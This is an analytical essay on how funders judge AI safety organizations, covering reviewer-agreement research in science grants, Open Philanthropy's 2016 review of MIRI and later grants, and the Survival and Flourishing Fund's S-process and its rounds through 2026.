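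Boudreau and colleagues think that specialists notice faults that others miss. Rivalry could also make specialists harsh, but it should have lowered scores sharply for the very closest proposals, and scores instead rose steadily with distance from the evaluator's field. The choice of evaluator affected the ranking a lot. Using only the closest evaluators' scores, instead of all the scores, moved each of the 150 proposals by about 32 places on average. Two unrelated rankings would differ by about 50. Nobody knew which proposals were best, though, so the experiment can't prove that the specialists' ranking was more accurate.

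This suggests that an interpretability researcher would judge the technical quality of an interpretability proposal more harshly than a robotics professor would, whether or not either is an insider. If the effect were as large in AI safety, which nobody seems to have tested, a 6.5 from the closest specialist would be a better sign than a 7 from the most distant reviewer. A funder who sent one proposal to specialists and another to generalists and compared the raw scores would be unfair to the first proposal.

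The experiment provides much less evidence about how well reviewers judge whether work matters for risk. The evaluators were all medical researchers, who presumably agreed that hormone diseases were worth treating, whereas mainstream reviewers and insiders may disagree about whether the risk from AI is real. A mainstream reviewer might give a proposal a low score because she sees no point in it, even if she misses its technical faults. An insider might notice every fault but excuse them because the goal seems urgent. Insiders also tend to know whose proposal they are reading. At the US National Institutes of Health, where committees could see the applicants' names, Li found that proposals citing committee members were more likely to win funding.

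A second result from the medical school was that proposals combining topics in ways new to the medical literature tended to score lower, mainly because of low scores for the most unusual fifth. The team couldn't assign novelty at random, so the unusual proposals may have been worse. But if evaluators do undervalue unfamiliar ideas, mainstream reviewers may mark down safety work that doesn't look like ordinary machine learning, and insiders may mark down new agendas that don't look like the ones they know. Averaging the two groups' scores wouldn't correct for this.

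### Journals and joint panels

The planned alignment journal is meant to give safety research some of the checking that mainstream work gets. In their announcement, *An Alignment Journal*, the organizers propose to pay reviewers, credit them for their reviews and have them write an abstract of the paper. Academics currently get little credit for commenting on forum posts, so pay and recognition might attract reviewers from outside the safety community. A donor could also learn from a reviewer's abstract what an expert thinks the paper contributes, which acceptance alone wouldn't show.

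When the organizers announced the journal, they were still looking for editors and reviewers. They plan to focus on foundational research, and one reader of the announcement thought "theoretical AI safety" would describe the scope better than "alignment". The journal would therefore be more useful to a donor considering a group of mathematicians than to one considering a policy group.

Other projects already bring mainstream machine learning researchers and AI safety researchers together, though not to rate organizations. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists people from Oxford and Berkeley alongside staff of safety groups such as Apollo Research. The program committee of the *London Alignment Workshop* (2026) included a computer scientist from the University of Illinois, a Google DeepMind researcher and the head of FAR.AI.

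A grant panel could use a similar mix. The UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project already separates expert review from its final panel. A funder with the same two stages could have machine learning specialists judge the methods first, then have a panel of insiders and outsiders judge the relevance to risk. The panel would still disagree about how dangerous AI is, but the funder would know that this was the source of the disagreement.

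Few people can judge both whether a project is sound and whether it matters, and those who can may find it hard to stay independent. A professor might learn enough to judge both by spending a year studying AI safety, but by then she may also have a safety grant and several friends in the field, and a donor could no longer count on her as an outsider.

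## Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI

Open Philanthropy's 2016 review of MIRI is the best-documented case of insiders and mainstream reviewers rating the same research, because Open Philanthropy later published much of what they wrote. The research was part of MIRI's Agent Foundations agenda.

An agent, in this sense, is a system that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. MIRI wanted a mathematical theory of how an ideal agent would reason and decide when it has limited time to think and is itself part of the world it is thinking about. It believed existing theories failed in this situation. For example, standard probability theory assigns a probability of either 0 or 1 to the claim that some very distant digit of pi is a 7, because mathematics already determines the digit. A reasoner who can't do the calculation should presumably say 1 in 10, but turning that intuition into a general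 theory is hard. This is the problem of logical uncertainty. Another part of the agenda dealt with programs that reason about programs like themselves. A program might be designed to install a new version of itself only after proving the new version safe, but Kurt Gödel's theorems limit what a formal system can prove about its own proofs.

MIRI argued that engineers who lack a basic understanding of how a system ought to reason will make mistakes in designing it, and that even small mistakes could be catastrophic in a very capable system. It didn't expect advanced AI to run on formal logic.

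### Who reviewed what

MIRI chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months. Open Philanthropy had asked it to favor newer staff, because a bigger grant would pay for more people like them. This also kept out older work that MIRI might have done with Paul Christiano, an advisor who would be judging it. The five were therefore not quite MIRI's best work. In *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016), Soares, then MIRI's executive director, mentions another paper he had proposed and thought more likely to impress, but Open Philanthropy didn't include it.

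Open Philanthropy used four technical advisors: Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei. Two of them reviewed each of four papers. It also recruited seven computer science professors and a graduate student as outside reviewers. Three of the papers went to two outside reviewers each, and the fourth, on theorem proving, went to only one because it was hard to find anybody with the right background. That makes seven outside reviews from eight people, and Open Philanthropy doesn't explain the difference. MIRI hadn't yet written up a fifth result, on logical induction, and wanted it kept confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, a program officer at Open Philanthropy, reviewed it.

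Open Philanthropy asked the outside reviewers whether the arguments were reasonable, whether the results were new and hard to obtain, and whether they improved anyone's understanding of reasoning under limits. It asked only the advisors how far the work advanced MIRI's own agenda and how much doing more of it would help with AI risk.

Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand the agenda, including many conversations with MIRI's staff. Finally, he, two colleagues and the advisors met for a day to compare their impressions.

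### What the reviewers thought

Overall, the reviewers found the work technically nontrivial but unimpressive. Open Philanthropy summarized the advisors' view by comparing all the work they had reviewed to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without a supervisor. The advisors thought a supervised student would get substantially more done.

The notable exception was the paper on theorem proving, which showed how a proof-checking system could reason about its own proofs. The outside reviewer, whose report appears in Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016), called it an important milestone and guessed that about 20 people in the world could have started such a project right away. One advisor thought it looked like the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising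 than usual" as safety research because they expected advanced AI to rely on rules of thumb rather than on proving theorems.

The outside reviewers didn't always agree. Two reviewed a paper on making predictions when the correct answers arrive after longer and longer delays. One estimated that an expert could reproduce the results in a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write a correct proof. The other thought a competent graduate student could do it in a day or two. The second reviewer also believed that nobody else had studied unlimited delays, while the first cited a 2013 paper that allowed for them.

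The first reviewer also found gaps in the main proof that MIRI had missed, though they suspected that MIRI could fix them. Soares had written beforehand that he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result incorrect. He then conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and a colleague posted clarifications.

Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 for one year. It decided against $1.5 million a year for two years, which would have let MIRI hire four to six more researchers, though it thought there was a case for any amount between that and nothing. Some of its reasons for the grant had little to do with the papers. MIRI had been early to explain why it might be hard to give an AI system the right goals, it brought new people into the field, and its staff had put a lot of time into the review. Open Philanthropy also thought its own assessment might be wrong. The reviewers mostly hadn't liked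 the research, but a donor who saw only the size of the grant could have taken it as praise for that research.

### What can a predicted bad review show?

Before the reviews came in, Open Philanthropy asked Soares what he expected. He gave rough probabilities for the outside reviewers' verdicts:

| Paper | "Good" | "Meh" | "Bad" | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theorem proving | 10% | 65% | 25% | Strong praise |
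| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed reviews, counting the advisors' |
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Neither reviewer was much impressed |
| Delayed answers | 8% | 57% | 35% | Both thought the ideas simple, and one found gaps in the proof |

MIRI also predicted more broadly that reviewers were unlikely to be impressed unless they had much more time to discuss the work with its staff, and that this would probably be true whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress.

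If that is right, the bad reviews are weak evidence. Suppose a donor initially sees a 50% chance that MIRI has made real progress, and a reviewer would be unimpressed 95% of the time if it hadn't and 80% of the time if it had. An unimpressed review should then lower the donor's estimate only to 46%, while a favorable one should raise it to 80%. But if reviewers are unimpressed by real progress only 30% of the time, a bad review should lower the estimate to 24%.

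A lot therefore depends on whether MIRI was right about the reviewers, and any organization that expects bad reviews has a motive to say what MIRI said. The praise for the theorem-proving paper is evidence against MIRI's claim. Soares had thought most reviewers wouldn't understand the paper, yet the outsider who read it understood and admired it. That paper was closer to an established academic specialty than the others, though, so it may have been easier to appreciate. Dewey also thought the reviewers had generally described the papers accurately, which they couldn't have done if they had simply failed to follow them.

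In MIRI's defense, the review treated separately two papers that Soares had counted as a single result. *Inductive Coherence* was about assigning probabilities that respect the logical relations between statements, and the paper on delayed answers was about learning from patterns in which statements turn out to be true. Soares agreed with the reviewers that neither was very compelling alone, but he thought the interesting discovery was that the obvious methods for doing these two things conflicted. MIRI (2016) reported that the two papers had led directly to logical induction, which it considered much more significant. One advisor had noticed the conflict and thought it might be the more interesting part, but still wasn't very optimistic about it.

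Dewey had already had so much discussion with MIRI that more might not have changed the verdict. Soares later blamed himself for not persuading him. Midway through the process, Dewey had written down his understanding of MIRI's views, and Soares found many misunderstandings that he thought he should have caught earlier. A critic replied that weak research or a mistaken direction was a much better explanation, because Dewey had worked with MIRI before, and if MIRI couldn't persuade him in 100 hours, it was hard to see whom it could persuade.

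The reviews are good evidence that most of these papers weren't hard to produce, a point MIRI largely accepted. They are weaker evidence about whether the agenda was worth pursuing. Open Philanthropy called its low opinion of the agenda's potential "particularly tentative".

### The advisor who liked it most

Christiano had thought about these problems longer than the other advisors and tended to be the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand them more deeply and have a better sense of how the work could help. It counted this possibility as a reason to doubt its own negative assessment.

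But he may have spent so long on the problem because he shared MIRI's outlook from the start. Christiano had also written a paper with MIRI researchers.

Christiano was also developing an approach that rivaled MIRI's, in which people would train AI systems to reason in ways that humans approve of. Dewey relied heavily on Christiano's writing when he argued in 2017 that other research looked more promising than MIRI's. Christiano's good opinion of MIRI is somewhat more credible because he had an alternative of his own to promote. Dewey's case also suggests that knowing the work well doesn't always make people like it.

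Open Philanthropy had only one such advisor, so it couldn't tell which explanation was right. It would have needed several people who had studied the problem for years without being close to MIRI, and in 2016 there were hardly any.

### How the grants grew

MIRI's funding rose quickly after this lukewarm start:

| Date | Grant for general support | Period | Who set the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | Staff, after the review |
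| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | Staff |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 (including money added that November) | 2 years | Committee |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | Committee |

The 2017 grant raised Open Philanthropy's support from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year, about half of MIRI's budget. The main new evidence was the very positive outside review of logical induction. Open Philanthropy said its advisors' opinions, on balance, still left it skeptical of the research, but the case for a "nontrivial chance" of the research being extremely valuable had become much more robust. Earlier that year, Dewey had estimated about a 10% chance that a mature version of the research would significantly help people build safe AI. He still wanted to fund some of it, partly because few others would.

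It can be reasonable to give one favorable review this much weight. If good work in an unusual style rarely impresses outsiders, a favorable review from an outsider is stronger evidence than an unfavorable one. And a donor looking for a small chance of a very large benefit doesn't need most reviewers to agree.

But the number of people Open Philanthropy asked also matters. If each reviewer had a 5% chance of praising weak work, there would be a 49% chance that at least one of 13 independent reviewers (the 12 from 2016 and the new one) would praise it. Open Philanthropy said it had not previously found anyone similarly qualified who was similarly excited, but it didn't say how many people it had tried. The new reviewer's reputation makes it less likely that the praise was a fluke, but doesn't rule that out.

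The critic who doubted Soares's explanation had bet $1,000 that Open Philanthropy's next review of MIRI wouldn't be more favorable. He conceded after the larger grant, and the money went to MIRI.

A committee of staff and trusted outside advisors set the amounts of the next two grants. According to Open Philanthropy's *Committee for Effective Altruism Support*, members read material from the organizations, discussed it, and then each proposed a way to divide a fixed budget among them, with the option of saving some for later. Open Philanthropy averaged the proposals instead of seeking consensus, to leave room for individual judgment. Averaging lets one enthusiastic member raise a grant substantially. If four members would give an organization $1 million and a fifth would give it $6 million, it gets $2 million, twice what the majority wanted.

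Open Philanthropy said it had set up the committee because it found it hard to judge the right size for these grants and felt that it wasn't overseeing the organizations as closely as it should. It also warned that individual donors sometimes seemed to think it had investigated the organizations more deeply than it had. The committee ended in February 2022.

The warning applies to MIRI's 2020 grant from Open Philanthropy, which was then the largest in MIRI's history. MIRI (2020) calculated that the grant, together with money still due from 2019, would cover roughly 60% of its predicted budget for two years. Open Philanthropy said that it saw the basic pros and cons much as before, and that the committee's combined judgments had determined the amount. The grant's size was therefore not a sign that Open Philanthropy had looked at the research again and changed its mind.

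### MIRI changes direction

From 2017 to 2020, MIRI focused mainly on a new line of research that involved much more engineering, and it adopted a policy of keeping research private by default. The favorable review of logical induction had helped MIRI secure a grant that it could spend on this different work. Much of Open Philanthropy's money therefore supported research that the 2016 reviewers had never seen and that outsiders would have struggled to rate.

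In December 2020, Soares wrote that the new research had "largely failed". MIRI made policy and public communication its priorities in 2023, and *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (abramdemski, 2024) reported that it eliminated its Agent Foundations team the following year. These changes do little to vindicate the 2016 reviewers, because MIRI gave up on most technical research, not just the kind they had reviewed, when it no longer expected anyone to solve the alignment problem in time. In the comments on *MIRI's 2025 fundraiser* (2025), a MIRI employee still called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk at the time" and said that its ideas had become foundational to discussions of agency in AI. The same employee thought the later research push had been the right bet but had produced essentially nothing.

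### The advisors' forecast, ten years on

The advisors strongly agreed that the Agent Foundations work was especially unlikely to be useful if deep learning led to transformative AI within 20 years. Transformative AI means AI that changes the world about as much as the industrial revolution did, and deep learning is the method of training large neural networks on data. Ten of the 20 years have passed, and deep learning now underlies all the leading AI systems, so this scenario looks much more likely than it did in 2016.

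They also seem to have been right about what such systems would be like. One advisor, reviewing the theorem-proving paper, expected that people would have to build systems "trained to reason well but whose reliability is ultimately an empirical question". This fairly describes today's language models. Developers find out how reliable a model is mainly by testing it, and can't derive its reliability from a theory of ideal reasoning.

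This supports the advisors' reasons for thinking that the work wouldn't apply, but MIRI had never denied that AI might develop this way. In his reply to the reviews, Soares guessed that two other disagreements explained most of why MIRI's priorities differed from the advisors'. One was that he was more hopeful that basic research could change what kind of advanced AI came first. The evidence so far is against him, since deep learning advanced without a theory.

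He also thought it would be much harder to make a very capable system safe without understanding the principles of its reasoning. That is still in dispute. The MIRI employee who defended the Agent Foundations team argues that deep learning has made the problem worse, because developers now grow systems they don't understand instead of designing them piece by piece. If so, MIRI may have been right that deep learning systems would be dangerous without a theory, even though the advisors may also have been right that MIRI's own theory wouldn't help with them.

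## The case for following the keenest judge instead of the average

When Open Philanthropy more than doubled its yearly support for MIRI in 2017, its main new evidence was one very positive review. Some people think funders should usually decide this way, backing an organization that one informed judge loves over one that everybody considers fairly good.

Their first argument is that averaging treats a rater's lack of understanding as a proposal's lack of merit. Suppose a mathematician gives an unusual proposal 10 out of 10, and four people who can't follow it each give it a cautious 5. Its average is 6, so it ranks below a routine proposal that everyone gives a 7. The four people gave it a 5 only because they couldn't tell how good it was, but together their scores outweighed the score of the one person who could. The mathematician also can't score the unusual proposal above 10, even if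 she thinks it is worth a hundred times as much as the routine one.

The second argument is about risk. Suppose a routine project reliably does 6 units of good, while an unusual one has a 10% chance of doing 100 units and otherwise does nothing. The unusual project is worth 10 units on average, but it will probably fail. A funder who makes 50 such grants can expect about five successes and 500 units of good, compared with 300 from 50 routine grants, and the chance that all 50 fail is only about 0.5%. A donor with $100,000 may make only one grant, but it is one of many in the field, so she can reason the same way if she cares about the total good done.

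Both arguments assume that the enthusiast knows something the others don't. If she is just easily impressed, the average is better.

### How the S-process works

The Survival and Flourishing Fund has built its grant process, the S-process, around this idea. It says the system generally favors projects that "at least one Recommender is excited to fund" over those that every recommender is excited about. The "S" stands for simulation. In the second half of 2021, when six recommenders were distributing $9.6 million, it worked like this:

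1. Tallinn drew up a list of people he thought would make good recommenders and chose among them partly at random, aiming for varied views and a mix of old hands and newcomers.
2. For each applicant, every recommender entered the value of the first dollar, the amount beyond which more money would add nothing, and the shape of the curve between those points. They did the same for an imaginary applicant called "hold", which stood for saving the money for a later round.
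3. The recommenders investigated applicants, met to discuss them and revised their curves. The software highlighted disagreements that might be worth discussing.
4. Tallinn and the other funders decided how much money each recommender would direct.
5. The software then simulated the recommenders spending in turn. On each turn, one of them put $1,000 wherever that recommender's own curves gave the next dollar the highest value, until the money ran out.

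Recommenders with a conflict of interest could not fund the applicant concerned.

Suppose three recommenders value the first dollar to organization A at 10, 2 and 1, and each values the first dollar to organization B at 6. Every value curve falls in a straight line to zero at $100,000, and each recommender directs a third of the budget. The table compares letting the recommenders take turns with having a single spender use the average of the three curves. Amounts are rounded to the nearest $1,000.

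| Budget | Averaging the curves | Taking turns |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | A $1,000, B $29,000 | A $10,000, B $20,000 |
| $60,000 | A $19,000, B $41,000 | A $20,000, B $40,000 |
| $90,000 | A $36,000, B $54,000 | A $30,000, B $60,000 |

On average, the recommenders value A's first dollar at 4.3 and B's at 6. The averaging spender therefore gives A nothing until B has received about $28,000 and the value of B's next dollar has fallen to 4.3. When the recommenders take turns, A's supporter spends her whole $10,000 on A, and the other two spend theirs on B.

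With $90,000 to spend, A does better under averaging than under turn-taking. B's value has fallen so far that A looks good to the average judge, while under turn-taking A's supporter has run out of money and the other two still prefer B. Turn-taking guarantees each recommender a share, so it helps an unpopular organization most when the budget is small. A rule that followed the highest score would favor A much more strongly, giving it the first $40,000, because A's value to its supporter would not fall to 6 until then.

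Taking turns also avoids comparing one person's numbers with another's. If A's supporter multiplied all her scores by ten, A's average would rise to 34 and B's to 24, putting A ahead. The change would make no difference under turn-taking, because the software uses her numbers only to decide where her own money goes. This matters because recommenders don't share a unit. In 2021 their numbers worked more like rankings. None of the recommenders entered values that differed by factors of ten or a hundred, though at least one thought honest estimates would have.

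The method gives recommenders an incentive to free ride. A's supporter also values B at 6, but she never has to pay for it because the other two do. A recommender who expects somebody else to fund an organization can spend elsewhere, and in 2021 the recommenders could see roughly who was about to pay for what. They seem not to have taken advantage of this. Lightcone Commons, whose makers had worked on SFF's process, advertises a way to split costs fairly among funders who want to support the same project.

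Applicants gain by asking for more. If a recommender believes an organization could use $200,000 and enters a straight line, the value she assigns to each additional dollar has halved by the time the organization has received $100,000. If the organization persuades her that it could use $400,000, that value is still three-quarters of its starting level at $100,000, so the organization will probably get more. Recommenders can correct for this by entering a curve instead, but in 2021 they didn't correct for it fully.

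### The 2024, 2025 and 2026 rounds

SFF's rounds grew from $2 million at the end of 2019 (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF Grant & Application Announcements*) to $34.92 million in 2025. The table compares the 2025 round with the 2024 round (Survival and Flourishing Fund, *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement*, 2024) and with SFF's plans for 2026. The panels were the same size in both rounds, and SFF planned the same size for 2026.

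| Money directed by | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 (planned) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main Track | $11.78 million | $14.97 million | $10–20 million |
| Freedom Track | $3.29 million | $13.99 million | $2–4 million |
| Fairness Track | $2.26 million | $1.80 million | $2–4 million |
| Synthetic mean recommender | $1.69 million | $3.58 million | no figure |

The table leaves out $0.59 million of the 2025 total, the amount by which SFF's advance grants exceeded what the recommenders later recommended. The Secure AI Project, for example, had received $520,000 in advance, but the recommenders settled on $383,000. Nearly $10 million of the 2025 total was in matching pledges, which an organization could collect only by raising money from other donors. About $29 million of the recommended funding was for AI, according to *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025).

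The funder's choice of whom to trust made a large difference. SFF had expected the Freedom Track to direct $2–4 million in 2025, but its three recommenders directed almost as much as the Main Track's six. Freedom Track recommenders directed about $4.7 million each on average, compared with $2.5 million in the Main Track and $0.6 million in the Fairness Track. Much of the Freedom Track's money went to organizations that hadn't applied under the theme of freedom.

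SFF does not rely entirely on enthusiasts. The "synthetic mean recommender" in the table is a simulated panelist who spends according to the average of everyone's curves. It directed about a tenth of the money in 2025, weighted so that each real recommender had equal influence. Its biggest recommendation was $676,000 for FAR.AI, which received only $243,000 from the three tracks together. FAR.AI may be an organization that many recommenders like but few put first. The synthetic recommender gave nothing to MIRI, although MIRI's total was among the largest in the round. This doesn't prove that the average recommender disliked MIRI, because MIRI's other funding may already have covered its most valuable work.

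Of the 88 recommendations the Survival and Flourishing Fund published for 2025, 30 got all their money from a single track. Recommenders could also publicly disown a grant, and at least two did so for Ovelle Bio, a company that still received a recommendation of $667,000.

In the simulations of larger budgets that the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) published for other donors, METR would have received a further $220,000 if SFF had another $5 million to give away, and $1,210,000 if it had another $15 million, the largest amount for any organization in that scenario. A small donor might read this as a sign that METR could use a lot more money, though not that it was the recommenders' most urgent choice. The $15 million scenario is also more speculative, because Tallinn's own curves covered only the first $5 million and SFF divided the remaining $10 million among the recommenders in proportion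 to his existing preferences.

For 2026, the Survival and Flourishing Fund planned to distribute $20–40 million, with main-round results due in September. It also added separate rounds for climate change, animal welfare and human self-enhancement, each with $2–4 million and its own recommenders. Their results were due by the end of November.

### The keenest judge may be the most mistaken

A funder who follows the most enthusiastic judge can end up following the one who has most overestimated the organization. Economists call this problem the winner's curse when it happens in auctions. In an auction for an oil field, for example, nobody knows how much oil is in the ground, and the highest bidder is often the one who has overestimated it most.

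Suppose an organization's true value is 5, and each rater's score is off by a random error with a standard deviation of 2. The average score will tend to be close to 5 however many people rate it. The highest score will average about 6.7 with three raters and 8.3 with twelve, so asking more people increases the error. Suppose a second organization has a true value of 7 and is easier to judge, so the errors have a standard deviation of only 0.5. Its highest score from twelve raters will average about 7.8. A funder who follows the highest score will usually pick the first organization, even though it is worse, because its scores vary more. This is a problem in AI safety, where many organizations are hard to judge.

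SFF's 2021 round shows how this might happen. The recommenders had more money than they could easily place, and any one of them would have returned a substantial part of the budget if given all of it. Together they spent nearly all of it, because each was willing to fund things the others would have passed over. An applicant didn't need a passionate supporter, since it was usually enough for one recommender to think that funding it was better than saving the money. When money is plentiful, a process meant to find projects that someone strongly favors can end up funding ones with only lukewarm support.

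Defenders of the process can reply that recommenders talk to one another before grants are made. A colleague can point out a serious flaw that the enthusiast has missed, and she can explain anything important that she knows. In 2021, several organizations that recommenders had at first wanted to support got nothing after others argued that these organizations would do harm. But discussion works only if somebody has looked closely at the applicant. Usually at most one recommender investigated, and spent only a few hours on it. Some applicants received six- or seven-figure grants on very little evidence.

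The funder can also limit the damage by giving less money to recommenders whose judgment he doubts. In the invented example, A's supporter could move only a third of the budget, however wrong she was. Tallinn can adjust the final grants too. These protections are real, but the first depends on knowing who judges well, and it may take years to find out whether a grant was a mistake.

A third protection would be to let recommenders vote against a grant. The S-process had no negative votes in 2021, so its calculation treated a project the same whether a recommender thought it useless or dangerous. If the third recommender in the example thought A would do harm and valued its first dollar at −8, A's average would drop from 4.3 to 1.3, but under turn-taking its supporter would still give it $10,000. One recommender proposed allowing negative numbers that everyone could see. Under the rules at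 the start of that round, any recommender could keep a grant off the public list but couldn't stop it. The recommenders unanimously gave up this power because anyone who didn't use it would have seemed to endorse every grant on the list. In later rounds, recommenders could publicly disendorse a grant, but this didn't stop it either.

The case for following the keenest judge is much stronger when the funder stands to lose only the grant, as with an eccentric theory of agency that may turn out to be worthless. The lack of a veto matters more when a project could speed up dangerous research or discredit the field with legislators, because some of the harm would fall on people who never supported it.

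### Do scientists prefer projects that divide reviewers?

At the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), panel members score each proposal from 1 to 9. NIH then funds proposals in order of average score until the money runs out, with exceptions about 5% of the time. Critics say this favors safe, incremental work.

In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader (2023) tested whether scientists would do the same if they were in charge. They showed 313 biomedical researchers who had won NIH grants the titles and abstracts of real projects and 30 invented reviewer scores for each. The researchers ranked the projects four at a time in order of funding priority. Because the team assigned the scores at random, it could separate the effect of a high average from the effect of disagreement.

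The researchers cared far more about the average score, but they also preferred projects that divided reviewers. Raising a project's average by one standard deviation made them 18 percentage points more likely to choose it, from a baseline of 33%. Raising the variance of its scores by one standard deviation added 1.8 percentage points. They would accept an average score 0.1 points lower in return for one more unit of variance. On a scale where 9 is the best score, they would be about equally happy with a project that every reviewer scored 7.1 and one that half the reviewers scored 6 and half scored 8.

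That is very different from letting the keenest judge decide. The team estimates that adding this preference to the usual average would change about 5% of funding decisions. The estimate rises to 10% if it uses the preferences of researchers who knew more about a project's subject, because they were more tolerant of disagreement. This fits the idea that people who understand a field see promise in its disputed projects, though it doesn't show that they are right.

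A second experiment, with 250 other researchers, suggests that the preference for disputed projects depends on having enough money. Each researcher chose four projects out of ten and then had to drop one. They tended to drop projects that reviewers disagreed about. When the budget grew instead, they showed little interest in adding disputed projects. A donor who can afford only one grant may be just as cautious, even if the field as a whole would gain from more risk.

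Only about 9% of the scientists whom Carson and colleagues contacted completed either experiment, and those who think NIH is too cautious may have been more willing to take part. More importantly, the experiments measured what scientists wanted to fund, not how the projects turned out. A better test would randomly assign real proposals to different funding rules and track the results for years, but the team thought this was probably politically infeasible.

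In *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, Barnett, Glisson and Gallo (2018) compared reviewers' scores for funded biomedical applications with citations to the resulting papers. Applications with better average scores earned more citations, but those that divided reviewers earned no more than the rest.

This is evidence against giving disputed proposals a bonus, but it isn't conclusive. The study covered only funded applications, so it can't show how those rejected because of a few bad scores would have performed. The argument for backing an enthusiast also depends on rare, very large successes, which a modest sample could easily miss. And citations might not reflect a safety project's value, since a project could prevent a disaster but earn few citations, or earn many without affecting the risk.

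## How far qualified reviewers agree: evidence from science grants

Some people would give expert ratings little weight, however a donor combines them. Suppose one qualified reviewer would give an organization 8 out of 10 and another would give it 4. If the organization's grant depends on which of them happens to read the application, the score reflects the reviewer as much as the organization. A funder might do nearly as well by drawing lots, which would take much less time.

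Most of the evidence on how far qualified reviewers agree comes from science funding. Marsh, Jayasinghe and Bond (2008) studied 10,023 ratings of applications to the Australian Research Council and concluded that its funding decisions depended substantially on chance. In *Why do reviewers disagree?* (2026), Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues quote Marsh's team as saying that the "most basic, broadly supported, and damning criticism" of grant review is that independent assessors don't agree well enough.

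### Same proposals, new reviewers

In a 1981 study of how far reviewers agree, Cole, Cole and Simon had 150 proposals to the US National Science Foundation (NSF) reviewed again. The sample included 25 funded and 25 rejected proposals from each of three programs: chemical dynamics, solid-state physics and economics. About four new reviewers scored each proposal. Their scores would have reversed 25% of the decisions, compared with 50% for coin tosses. The researchers concluded that whether a proposal was funded depended about half on the proposal and its applicant, and half on the "luck of the reviewer draw".

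Harnad (1985), in *Rational Disagreement in Peer Review*, thought the NSF study had overdramatized a fairly ordinary result. The study counted a reversal whenever a proposal was in the top half of one ranking and the bottom half of the other, but NSF's officials didn't decide by average score alone. They also read the reviewers' comments and, in economics, had a panel's advice, which the study didn't replicate. The old and new average scores had correlations of 0.60 to 0.66. If scores follow a bell curve, correlations of that size imply that 27% to 30% of proposals will switch halves, so the 25% reversal rate adds almost no information.

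Later experiments with applications to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) found much less agreement. Pier, Raclaw and colleagues (2017), in *Your comments are meaner than your score*, recruited 42 experienced scientists for four mock panels, which together scored 25 real applications for cancer research. On each panel, three reviewers first scored an application alone, from 1 (best) to 9. Their agreement was 0.08 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The team published a second analysis in 2018, covering 43 reviewers and 25 applications, and estimated a reliability of exactly zero. Reviewers also differed in how they turned a given number of strengths and weaknesses into a score.

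### What discussion does to agreement

The mock panels then met to discuss the applications that had scored in the top half. Discussion brought the members of each panel much closer together, but it didn't bring the panels closer to one another:

| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | Assigned reviewers, before discussion | Assigned reviewers, after discussion | Whole panel, after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
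| Within a panel | 0.09 | 0.55 | 0.67 |
| Between panels | 0.23 | 0.10 | −0.05 |

One application, given the pseudonym Molloy, averaged 3.0 among the reviewers on each of two panels before the panels met. After the first panel's discussion, all three reviewers announced a 4. The chair then remarked that "these are pretty serious concerns" for such a good score, and all three changed to a worse score, 5. The second panel's reviewers ended with the same 3.0 average. A third panel did not discuss the application because its reviewers had rated it too poorly.

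Only 12 applications were discussed by two or more panels, so the apparent fall in agreement between panels could be chance. The figure of 0.67 also somewhat overstates agreement, because NIH expects other panel members to score within the assigned reviewers' range or say when they don't. Discussion may seldom change funding outcomes. *Grant reviewer perceptions of the quality, effectiveness, and influence of panel discussion* cites estimates that it moves only 10–13% of proposals across the funding line.

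Even so, a donor who hears that a panel agreed should find out whether its members scored the proposal before or after discussing it. Hesselberg and colleagues point out that people can converge because of authority or groupthink without learning anything about the proposal. Recommenders for the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) revise their curves after discussing applicants, so agreement among six of them could be much weaker evidence than agreement among six people who judged separately.

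### How many reviewers would be enough?

If one reviewer's score is unreliable, a funder can average several. Forscher, Cox and colleagues (2019) estimated how many are needed in *How many reviewers are required to obtain reliable evaluations of NIH R01 grant proposals?* They had 412 scientists each review three proposals from a set of 48. NIH had funded half of these on first submission and rejected the other half, though it later funded revised versions. Each proposal received about 26 independent reviews, enough to separate differences between proposals from differences between reviewers.

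NIH typically assigns three reviewers to a proposal. Forscher and colleagues estimated that the average of three overall scores had a reliability of 0.2, and that a reliability of 0.5 would require 12 reviewers.

The step from three reviewers to 12 follows from the definition of the intraclass correlation. Call the variance between proposals V and the variance among reviewers of the same proposal E. Averaging the scores of n independent reviewers leaves V unchanged but divides E by n:

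reliability of the average = V ÷ (V + E/n)

A reliability of 0.2 with three reviewers means that V is one-fifth of V + E/3, so E must be 12 times V. With 12 reviewers, E/n is therefore equal to V, and the reliability is V ÷ 2V, or 0.5. A single reviewer has a reliability of 1/13, or about 0.08. If r stands for this single-reviewer figure, the same relationship becomes the Spearman-Brown formula:

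reliability of the average = nr ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

Each extra reviewer helps less than the one before. Going from 0.5 to 0.75 would take 24 more reviewers, for a total of 36. The formula also assumes that reviewers make independent errors, but adding reviewers does not correct a mistake they all share.

Reviewers agreed most about the applicant's qualifications, where the ratings of three reviewers had a reliability of about 0.3. Forscher and colleagues suspect that reviewers were counting publications and past grants. Different people can get similar counts whether or not those counts predict good research. Agreement was especially poor on a project's significance, where reaching a reliability of even 0.5 would take at least 17 reviewers. This is discouraging for AI safety donors, because significance is the criterion closest to what they want to know.

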